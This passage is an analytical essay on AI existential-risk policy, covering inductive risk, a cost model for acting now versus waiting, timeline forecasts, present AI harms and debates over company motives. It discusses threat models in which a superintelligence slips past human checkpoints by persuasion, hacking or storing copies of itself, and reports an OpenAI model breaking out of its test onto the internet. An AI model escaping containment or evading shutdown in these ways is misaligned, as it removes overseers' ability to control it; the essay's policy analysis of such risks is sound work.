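Proponents sometimes claim only very cautiously that advanced AI is near. In August 2025 Bensinger and colleagues wrote that they would be "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. The urgency comes from the possibility that it arrives within a year or two, which they don't predict.

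### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence a scientist needs before accepting a hypothesis depends on what happens if the hypothesis is wrong. A manufacturer should be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that their bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

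Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied that scientists can report a probability and let officials decide, without accepting or rejecting a hypothesis themselves. Heather Douglas answered in 2000 that the consequences of error matter long before anyone reports a number. Pathologists who study whether dioxins cause cancer in rats must classify ambiguous slides of liver tissue, and if they count those slides as harmless, a dangerous chemical is more likely to be judged safe. Someone who tests AI models faces the same choice when a transcript might show either deception or confusion.

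*Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) holds that an algorithm that makes life-or-death treatment decisions on its own needs much stricter evidence than an online symptom checker. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) extends this reasoning to definitions of human-level AI, because they can also have large social effects.

Suppose acting on a false alarm causes harm A, ignoring a real danger causes harm B, and the danger is real with probability p. Acting is better when pB > (1 − p)A, or equivalently when p > A/(A + B). If ignoring a real danger would cause 99 times as much harm as acting on a false alarm, acting is better whenever the probability of danger is above 1%.

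*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) concludes that anyone who wants to set aside the risk of extinction from AI needs an exceedingly strong case, while those who raise it need a much weaker one. That is right about whether to take the risk seriously, but how much evidence is needed to justify acting on it depends on the action. Funding a research team costs very little, while a thirty-year ban might prevent AI from saving millions of lives. Evidence that justifies the research can therefore fall well short of justifying the ban.

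Like the Wingspread Statement, *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) places the burden of proof on developers. It concedes that complete proof of safety is unlikely in some fields, so someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

Lower standards of evidence also let in bad arguments. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, worries about existential risk from AI but sympathises with people who want policy to rest on established science. She suspects that loosening this norm would lead to vaccine bans more often than to thoughtful AI rules. Opponents of vaccines, too, can claim that ignoring the danger would be catastrophic. Officials can use inductive risk to decide how to respond to a given probability, but not to judge whether that probability is reasonable.

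### Whether the disputes will be settled in time

Irving's case for acting now depends on the claim that the basic disputes about AI will still be unresolved when it is too late to change course. This is probably true of some of them. For example, people disagree about whether methods that control today's models would work on a system smarter than its overseers. The decisive test would be to build such a system, but if the pessimists are right, building it would cause the disaster they fear.

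Irving's claim doesn't automatically favour a pause, because people also disagree about whether a pause would help, and that dispute may last just as long. Evidence can also be useful without settling a dispute. A year of research that moved Irving's estimate of doom from 50% to 10%, or to 90%, could change which policy looked best.

Cotra agrees that science usually moves too slowly. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming that carbon dioxide from human activity would cause, and she says scientists reached a consensus on warming about eighty years later. Researchers studying AI have far less time. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI can do, ran a trial in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When her colleagues tried to study tools from late 2025, the experiment broke down because participants dropped out or changed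 what they worked on, fearing they would have to do their usual tasks without AI.

She nevertheless thinks researchers have a chance of agreeing in time. Superintelligence has not come without warning, and researchers have more to test with every new model. But she hopes for a consensus strong enough to justify serious technical standards, which researchers could plausibly reach while still disagreeing about whether superintelligence would kill everyone. She and Irving may therefore both be right.

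### Laws that take years

The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting slowly may expose citizens to harm, but acting without a robust technical understanding may produce badly designed rules, according to Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*.

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes both sides of the dilemma. He compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He writes that four years earlier AI could barely write a sensible line of code, and that it now writes most of the code at the leading AI developers. Congress can take several years to pass a law, so if it starts only when the danger is obvious, the law may govern models that nobody uses any more.

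Amodei doesn't think acting earlier is always better. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic could foresee that AI might help people make biological weapons or might act against its makers' wishes, but it couldn't say what form these dangers would take or how to test for them. A detailed law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, so that lawmakers would have evidence to use later.

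By June 2026 he thought the evidence had arrived, mainly because of what Anthropic's Mythos models could do in cyberattacks. He wanted outside experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the others. He also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He added that AI might later require much stricter measures, but said, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

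Three months later Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down. This partly counts against urgency, since evidence came in and an important decision-maker responded. But it also shows that there may be little time between when it is too early to act and when it is too late. Amodei had waited years for good enough evidence, and when it came he judged that policy was already at least a year behind.

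Legislatures sometimes move quickly. In 2008 Congress passed its rescue of the banks within two weeks of the Treasury's proposal. But the banks were already failing, and money could still save them. A quick response to AI would help only if the warning came while people could still prevent the disaster. Lawmakers could shorten the delay by passing a law now that takes effect only if tests find a specified danger.

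### A model of waiting

In a simple model that combines these considerations, a government can act now at a cost C or wait a year, after which it will know whether the danger is real. The danger is real with probability p. If it is real, it will cause a loss L unless somebody acts, and acting removes a share r of that loss. If the government waits, there is a probability q that the chance to act disappears during that year.

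If the government acts now, it pays C and still expects to lose the part of the danger that its action doesn't remove:

C + p(1 − r)L

If it waits and the danger turns out to be unreal, it pays nothing. If the danger is real and the government can still act, it pays C and loses (1 − r)L. If it can no longer act, it loses all of L. The expected cost of waiting is therefore:

p[(1 − q)(C + (1 − r)L) + qL]

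Acting now has the lower expected cost when:

pqrL > C(1 − p(1 − q))

The left side is what the government expects to lose by missing its chance, and the right side is what it expects to save by waiting, mainly because it won't pay for protection if the danger isn't real. With p at 10%, r at 50% and q at 20%, L must be more than about 92 times C for the inequality to hold. If q is only 1%, L must be more than about 1,800 times C.

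The table gives the number of times larger than C the loss must be, with r at 50% throughout.

| Chance that a year's wait is too long (q) | Danger 1% likely | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19,800 | 1,800 | 202 | 24 |
| 20% | 992 | 92 | 12 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 398 | 38 | 6 | 2.4 |

Two people who both put the danger at 10% and agree about costs and benefits can still disagree about when to act if they assign different values to q. For someone 90% sure of disaster, q matters much less, because a year of research would probably confirm what they believe. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore hardly need the urgency premise, while people with moderate estimates depend on it.

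How much q matters also depends on the cost of the action. At the $7 million per life that Shulman and Thornley use, the deaths of 330 million Americans would be a loss of about $2,300 trillion, roughly 5,800 times the cost of a $400 billion safety programme. If the programme halved a 10% danger, acting now would be better even with q at 1%. If the only measure that worked were a halt costing $10 trillion, the loss would be 230 times the cost, and the government should act now if q is 20% but wait if it is 1%.

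The model leaves out a good deal:

- The year may not reveal the truth. If it taught the government nothing, waiting would have no advantage, and with p at 10% and r at 50% it should act now whenever L is more than 20 times C, even if q is tiny. If Irving is right about the disputes, this is closer to the real situation.
- The truth may take longer to emerge. If it takes five years, and each year carries a 20% chance of being too late, the total chance of missing the opportunity is 67%. The required loss falls from 92 to about 29 times C.
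- People may learn to act better. If a year of research raised r from 50% to 70%, waiting would be better however large L was, because an 80% chance of removing 70% of the loss is worth more than certainly removing half. Amodei's case against a pause in 2023 was of this kind.
- The government can choose among several measures. It can start with a cheap one, or take an expensive one and reverse it if the evidence is reassuring.
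- Acting might fail or make things worse, which depends on the remedy.

The model also ranks choices by expected loss, so it won't persuade anyone who agrees with Jonas that nobody may gamble with humanity at all.

### Checkpoints before a catastrophe

Some critics think that q is close to zero because people would see a catastrophe coming. In their 2023 *Noema* essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible. They argue that it could not do without people unless it had automated mines, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data centres, and that robots improve much more slowly than software. They add that it could not kill large numbers of people directly without controlling weapons that governments now hold.

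Each of these steps is a checkpoint where people could intervene, so "we will know in advance" when the threat becomes credible. Richards and colleagues support some research on the risk, but don't think the risk should be a global priority until then. This is a serious objection to urgency because it doesn't depend on optimism about what a superintelligence would want.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda and co-authors identify five checkpoints: whether to build a superintelligence, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the economy, whether to give the superintelligence access to weapons, and whether to shut it down. They doubt the last four are reliable, partly because a superintelligence would be skilled at persuasion and trading. It might also hack into a weapons laboratory without being given access. It could store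 copies of itself in many places, or become so much a part of power grids and banks that switching it off would disrupt the whole society.

Richards and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They suggest countering manipulation by AI the way people counter phishing, with training and software. But some people still fall for phishing, and a superintelligence might need only a few successes. Their argument also addresses only extinction. AI systems could take over most important decisions, perhaps permanently, while people still ran the mines and power stations.

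The first checkpoint, which Swoboda and co-authors find more promising, works only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and then cooperate to stop. Recognising the danger is difficult because models have gained abilities that their developers did not predict, and because methods for examining a model's internal workings can produce plausible but misleading explanations. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who hopes such methods can demonstrate that a model is misaligned but says that "failure to do so tells us little". A checkpoint that relies on them might therefore catch some dangerous models, but it couldn't show that a model is safe. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, call for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI.

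A company could reach an important AI threshold months before the public hears of it. Bengio and Stix (2025), in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, warn about AI that companies develop and use internally, often in private. Companies also have a poor record of cooperation. When the 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause, no leading company joined.

The history Cotra describes counts against relying on checkpoints. People used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet, or let them run without a human approving each step. Each of these could have served as a checkpoint, but developers have now done all three. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, once asked about a scenario in which AI wipes out humanity, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" People did notice the arrival of autonomous agents, but no one had a rule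 for when to stop or the authority to enforce one.

Still, warnings have had some effect. The incidents of 2026 helped to change Amodei's mind, and Britain and the United States both now have bills to ban superintelligence. The likelihood of further warnings is a reason to lower q, but not to zero. It is also a reason for governments to set up inspectors, tests and agreed limits before a dangerous model appears, since they may otherwise pass the checkpoint without knowing it.

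### Preparing without prioritising

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) takes a position between urgent action and waiting. It accepts that protective measures will become necessary as AI approaches general intelligence, but argues that until then policymakers should understand the threat while spending most of their time and energy on more urgent problems. It also supports continued research on the misalignment of current models, partly because this may offer clues about the more distant danger.

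The commentary predicted a long wait because progress seemed to be slowing. Larger training runs were bringing smaller improvements, and "reasoning" models had improved mostly in fields such as mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. In a March 2025 survey, 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence.

Given those beliefs, the advice was sensible. If q is very small, a government does better to fund research and leave expensive measures for later. But the beliefs were soon out of date. By November 2026, sixteen months after the commentary appeared, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Congress often takes longer than sixteen months to pass a major law. Anyone who prepares without prioritising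 should therefore decide in advance what evidence would change their priorities.

Some preparation makes sense on almost any estimate of the danger. Henry reports that Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto in 2026 that people need to be prepared whether they put the probability at 5%, 50% or 90%. Henry argues that learning to read what AI models compute is worthwhile at any odds, though the odds should determine how much to spend on it. This argument supports more research but can't settle whether to halt development, which would cause large losses if the danger isn't real.

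### When advanced AI might arrive

Forecasts of arrival are the most direct evidence about q. Two from 2026 disagree by more than twenty years. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave new forecasts for the AI Futures Project. The other forecast comes from experts who answered a survey in April and May, published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The two groups define their milestones differently:

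- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists, roughly, when a company would choose AI researchers with no humans over a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.
- Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the institute's survey, is a commercially available system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, measured against 2025 performance, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

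Everyone behind the November update thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher will more likely than not arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. The institute asked when more than half of its panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100. Assuming it does happen by then, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

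Different definitions explain part of the gap. A company could use superhuman AI researchers for some time before anyone sold a cheap system that could do every office job, and the panel might take longer still to agree that one existed. But the two groups also disagree about the pace of progress. The November forecasters expect AI to surpass the top experts at virtually everything within a few years at most, which is a harder standard than beating a professional at the 90th percentile.

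The panel's record on short-term questions suggests that its forecasts of AI progress are too slow. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. By 8 May METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters were among those who underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a survey from December 2024, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems.

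However, Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output so far. The institute's definition of AGI depends on performance across whole occupations, so the panel may be less wrong about 2050 than its errors in forecasting benchmarks suggest.

The AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts also have problems. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported in April that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Eli Lifland's median was then January 2030, with an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070. In the same month, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's estimate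 implied by November. The group published its new forecast quickly, warned of possible errors, and could not say with confidence why the old model had failed. A different surprise might push the dates back again. According to the International AI Safety Report, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, progress before 2030 could plausibly plateau, continue at its current rate or "accelerate dramatically".

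The forecasts imply very different values of q, the chance of missing the opportunity to act. The panel's figures give AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, or roughly 1.5% a year. If AGI's arrival ended the chance to act, L would have to be about 1,200 times C, with p at 10% and r at 50%. The November forecasters think that a misaligned AI researcher improving its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position, and that one will probably exist within about a year. With q at 50% and the same p and r, L would have to be only 38 times C. The real value of q might be lower, because people could still intervene after either milestone, or higher, because preparation takes time.

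An official who can't tell which group is right should give the faster forecast some weight. Someone who gives the November forecast only a 10% chance of being right, and otherwise trusts the panel, should put q at about 6%. That is four times the panel's figure, and it lowers the required loss from about 1,200 to about 285 times the cost of acting.

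## Present harms and the charge of distraction

AI is already hurting people in smaller ways while governments decide how urgent the danger from superintelligence is. Critics say that talk of extinction makes this worse by distracting from present harms. Their charge usually combines three claims. The first is that people who hear about extinction worry less about what AI does today. The second is that efforts to prevent extinction take money and lawmakers' time that would otherwise go to present harms. The third is that present harms ought to come first because they are certain and have identifiable victims.

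Any of these claims could be true without the others. Donors might move money from research on bias to research on alignment even while the public grew more worried about both. Even if talk of extinction did no harm to present victims, someone could still think they deserved priority.

### The critics and the harms they mean

Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, is probably the best-known proponent of the charge. According to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), Google fired her in 2020 over a paper that warned of the costs of large language models and their tendency to promote racism. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she complains that the heads of AI companies market faulty systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent". She says they lobby to police themselves to avoid liability under existing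 laws.

In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue that extinction makes such good headlines that it draws attention away from immediate threats. They retell a Buddhist story about a hare that is hit by a falling fruit and decides the world is ending. The hare starts a stampede that would have carried all the animals into the sea if a lion hadn't stopped them. Even so, they want people to take extinction risk seriously alongside other concerns.

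Three other critics made the charge in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, says that a decade of "Doomer" talk has mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, wants urgent legislation against fraud, child abuse imagery, copyright violation and political deepfakes. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, adds data centres and the use of AI in war to the list of present harms.

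The table gives a documented case for most of these harms and for two others that Jecker and colleagues list, false information and loss of privacy.

| Harm | A documented case |
|---|---|
| Bias | In a preliminary study, GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment advice depending on a patient's race or gender |
| False information | In 2023 a US court fined a lawyer $5,000 for a brief that cited precedents ChatGPT had invented |
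| Fraud | In 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup paid fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues |
| Child abuse imagery | In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found nearly 3,000 illegal AI-made images on one dark-web forum |
| Political deepfakes | In January 2024 a phone call in an imitation of President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters to skip the primary |
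| Copyright violation | In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in German song lyrics |
| Loss of privacy | Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from the internet, without asking the people in them, for a face-recognition service |
| Pollution from data centres | Google's greenhouse gas emissions rose 48% from 2019 to 2023, partly because its data centres used more electricity |

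None of these harms requires superintelligence, and some victims can't easily protect themselves. The lawyer could have looked up the precedents, but a patient has no way of knowing that the same model would have given different advice to someone of another race.

### What alarming headlines do to people's worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about attention on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Two used American participants, and the third was split evenly between Americans and Britons. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in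 the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers.

Participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be, though not every experiment included all three questions. The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but had no consistent effect on their views of immediate harms. On average, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

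One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi were testing dozens of hypotheses, some of which would appear to be confirmed by chance. After they corrected for this, the P-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The third experiment asked the same question of a larger sample and found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so the true effect is unlikely to be a drop as large as the earlier one.

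This is good evidence of how a few headlines affect people's answers immediately afterwards, but months of coverage might have a different effect. Respondents could also give both extinction and fraud a nine, whereas a parliament has limited time and a foundation has limited money to divide between them. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes claims only that debate about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones.

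The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

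Alarm may also do damage in other ways. According to Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), overstating what AI can do has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready. Someone who believes that a machine could outwit humanity may be slow to question a diagnosis it makes. That seems plausible, but Hoes and Gilardi's main results don't test it, since a person can worry about biased software and still trust it too much.

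### Money and laws

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs the claim about resources. On this account, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies turn the discussion to future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. Together, these effects are supposed to distract from present harms.

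Swoboda and co-authors find little support for any of this. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains the growth better than fear does. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, so readers may want to check these examples, which are matters of public record.

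In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the House of Lords' view that apocalyptic concerns are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

Funding for work on present harms also continued. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, soon after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the foundation gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for similar causes.

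But nobody knows what would have happened without the extinction debate. Lawmakers might have passed stronger rules on bias, and the foundations might have given more. The British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, which concentrated on extreme risks, is some evidence for the charge. Most of the evidence against it dates from 2023 and 2024, long before Coxon's resignation alarmed Congress. So the claim that extinction talk diverts law and money remains unproven, though comparing what legislatures and foundations did before and after September 2026 could test it.

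Marcus estimates that people worried about extinction have raised perhaps a billion dollars. A critic who says this came at the expense of AI's present victims would need to show that the donors would otherwise have helped them. Many of the donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. Jecker and colleagues quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who asks why anyone following its logic would buy "anti-malarial nets when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". If the money would otherwise have gone to malaria nets, the people who lost out are children in countries with malaria. That may well be a more serious charge, but it has little to do with how governments should divide their attention between different dangers from AI.

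Ball makes a narrower criticism that is easier to defend, which is that describing an AI as rogue may make people forget to ask whether the company behind it was negligent. When the OpenAI model broke out of its test and entered Hugging Face, reports said it had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards, left the model a route to the internet, and could have turned it off at any time. But people can worry about rogue AI and corporate negligence together, and those who fear extinction have an especially strong reason to want careless companies held liable.

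### Whether present victims come first

People who call the risk of extinction a "distraction" assume that it is the less important subject. *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that asked for "serious discussion about actual risks". A 5% chance of extinction is an actual risk to everyone alive, but if the chance is one in a billion, the editorial is right that it deserves very little time. Much of the disagreement about distraction is therefore about the probability premise.

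The moral claim is more interesting because it might hold even if the risk of extinction is substantial. Its defenders can point to the certainty of present harms, their identifiable victims, or the kind of people who suffer them.

The size of a harm matters as well as its certainty. Suppose that a hospital programme costs $10 million and is sure to save 100 patients. Spending the same money on AI safety would save as many living people on average if it lowered the risk of extinction by one in 80 million. Nobody can show that any particular $10 million would do this, small as the reduction sounds, whereas the hospital can count the patients it saves. The argument from certainty works best as an argument about remedies, because people who work on present harms can find out whether they are succeeding and stop wasting money if they aren't. This is a good reason to keep funding such work, but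 it doesn't justify spending nothing on a much larger danger.

The appeal to identifiable victims draws on people's willingness to pay far more to rescue one trapped miner than to prevent accidents that would kill several miners whose names they don't know. Perhaps they are right to, since they would have to justify a refusal to the miner, but a hospital that always put identified victims first would buy no vaccines. Extinction is also unusual because we already know who the victims would be. A 1% risk that AI kills everyone gives each living person a 1% risk of being killed, and each of them can object to it. Jecker and colleagues say that people who never exist aren't wronged by not existing, which is a fair reply to Bostrom's count of future lives but doesn't affect the claims of the eight billion people alive now.

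The best case for giving present harms priority is that the people who suffer from bad AI often had no say in it and get few of its benefits. Jecker and colleagues cite an estimate that a typical home in the United States can add a new piece of digital data every six seconds. A typical home in Mozambique adds none, because about nine in ten people there are offline. Developers are therefore likely to train AI on data that leaves them out. The article on the Global Digital Compact accuses wealthy parties in richer countries of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

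A company whose product has harmed someone owes that person a remedy, however small the harm is compared with the risk of extinction. Funding research on superintelligence does not fulfil that duty, just as a driver who knocks down a pedestrian has to stop and help even if he was on his way to give blood. A government dividing its budget is in a different position, because it has duties to protect people from both present harms and extinction. Extinction would also kill the poor, who have even less say over superintelligence than over the software that misjudges them now.

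Jecker and colleagues also argue that it would be inconsistent to halt AI because it might end humanity while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant germs, which they assume are at least as likely to do so. Toby Ord would dispute that assumption, since he thinks AI is a hundred times more likely than nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. A government could also resolve the inconsistency by doing more about the other dangers.

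### Audits that serve both aims, and models that can't

Many policies help with both kinds of harm. Outside auditors need a legal right to test a model and see its records, whether they are checking if it gives women worse medical advice or if it deceives its overseers. An office that collects incident reports can record both a wrong diagnosis and an agent that breaks into a stranger's server. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers AI used in hiring and also makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce large-scale risks.

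Reducing present harms may also lower the risk of extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing systems can worsen other existential risks without becoming superintelligent. For example, AI-made conspiracy theories about a disease could help it spread, and a society that no longer agrees on basic facts would find it harder to respond.

The overlap is limited. Auditors mostly find the problems they look for, and an agency with ten engineers has to choose which to look for first. Swoboda and co-authors, who mostly reject the distraction argument, admit that removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

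The two aims conflict most directly over open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers learned in training) so that anyone can run and alter the model. People who mainly fear bias and concentrated power have good reason to favor this. Outside researchers can look for bias without asking permission, a clinic in Mozambique can adapt the model to its own patients, and a few companies have less power over everybody else. But anyone can also remove the safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back, so people who mainly fear engineered plagues or runaway agents have good reason to want the weights kept secret.

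Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is already leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated. Governments could reduce the conflict between guarding against superintelligence and studying present harms by restricting only the most capable models, since older models are enough for studying many of those harms. For the newest models, they would still have to choose between the dangers of restricting them and the dangers of leaving them unrestricted.

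### Why companies warn about their own products

Gebru's complaint is also about motive. If the warnings are insincere, a critic might think nobody needs to answer them. There are three common theories about why companies would exaggerate the danger. They may be advertising, since a machine that could end civilisation would have to be powerful. They may want to avoid scrutiny of the harm their products do now. Or they may want rules that only a few large companies can satisfy.

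In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) asks whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) calls the remedies in Amodei's September essay "relatively toothless" and sees no substantive sign that Anthropic is holding back its own models.

Alexander replied in October 2026 that all three theories are "clearly false". Surveys find that researchers without company ties are worried too. Some insiders have also risked money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

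Alexander also shows that Amodei held these fears long before he had a company. In October 2013, when he wasn't working in the technology industry, Amodei debated the danger from superintelligence at length with Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped competing AI developers could cooperate on safety. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies to avoid a dangerous race. Hedley remembers that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

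Alexander calls such plots "incredibly dumb". One reason to agree, given by Swoboda and co-authors, is that frightening politicians is more likely to bring a company more regulation than less.

The record from 2013 makes it very hard to believe that Amodei invented the danger to sell shares in 2026. It is weaker evidence about his judgement now, because he could benefit from a belief he sincerely holds. The same suspicion about money applies to optimists such as Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

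None of this answers Karpf, who thinks Amodei means what he says. Karpf complains that Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since he isn't worried enough to delay selling shares, and that every part of his plan would benefit Anthropic. For example, Amodei wants the government to require rivals to adopt testing that Anthropic already does.

Karpf is especially doubtful about the outside evaluators. Supervisors can do their job inside banks because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who work at Anthropic for a fifth of what the staff beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. Like Gebru, Karpf would make more use of existing law, and cites former US Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan's view that the agency could do much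 more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

Alexander and Karpf can both be right. People who sincerely want to prevent a disaster may still design rules that benefit themselves, perhaps without noticing. Having the government choose and pay the evaluators would answer much of Karpf's objection, and people who accept the whole survival argument have good reason to want this too.

Marcus's argument doesn't depend on bad motives either. He says that whenever people warn that AI will kill everyone, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". If so, even sincere warnings could speed up the AI development they warn against. But growing sales also gave investors a reason to invest, and Marcus doesn't separate the two causes.

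### Doubting a witness and refuting an argument

A speaker's motives and expertise matter when we have only the speaker's word. Marcus applies this well to Coxon, who worked at two leading companies and is a good witness to what people there believe. Coxon is not an expert on how a war between humans and machines would go, so his opinion on that counts for much less.

An argument doesn't depend on trust in the same way. A roofer who says your roof is about to collapse may want the work, which is a reason to get a second opinion, but it doesn't make the roof any safer. The journalist Josh Marshall dismisses the probability estimates as "spitballing" in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, but he also thinks critics on the left are too quick to say that the companies are just trying to scare people.

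The motive charge therefore matters more for some premises than for others. Anyone can examine the argument that training may give AI the wrong goals, and its strength doesn't depend on who makes it. But outsiders have to take Amodei's word for his estimate of the risk, and largely for how much AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic. Someone who distrusts the companies should give such claims little weight. Discounting them leaves the danger premise about as strong as before, but removes some of the evidence for urgency.

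## Whether a slowdown or ban would help, and at what cost

Even a reader who trusts every warning about AI still has to choose among the proposed remedies. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) argues that a decision to shut down frontier AI by treaty needs two claims besides the forecast of disaster: that a treaty is the best way to avert it, and that governments must adopt one now. Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues for these two claims far less fully than for the forecast.

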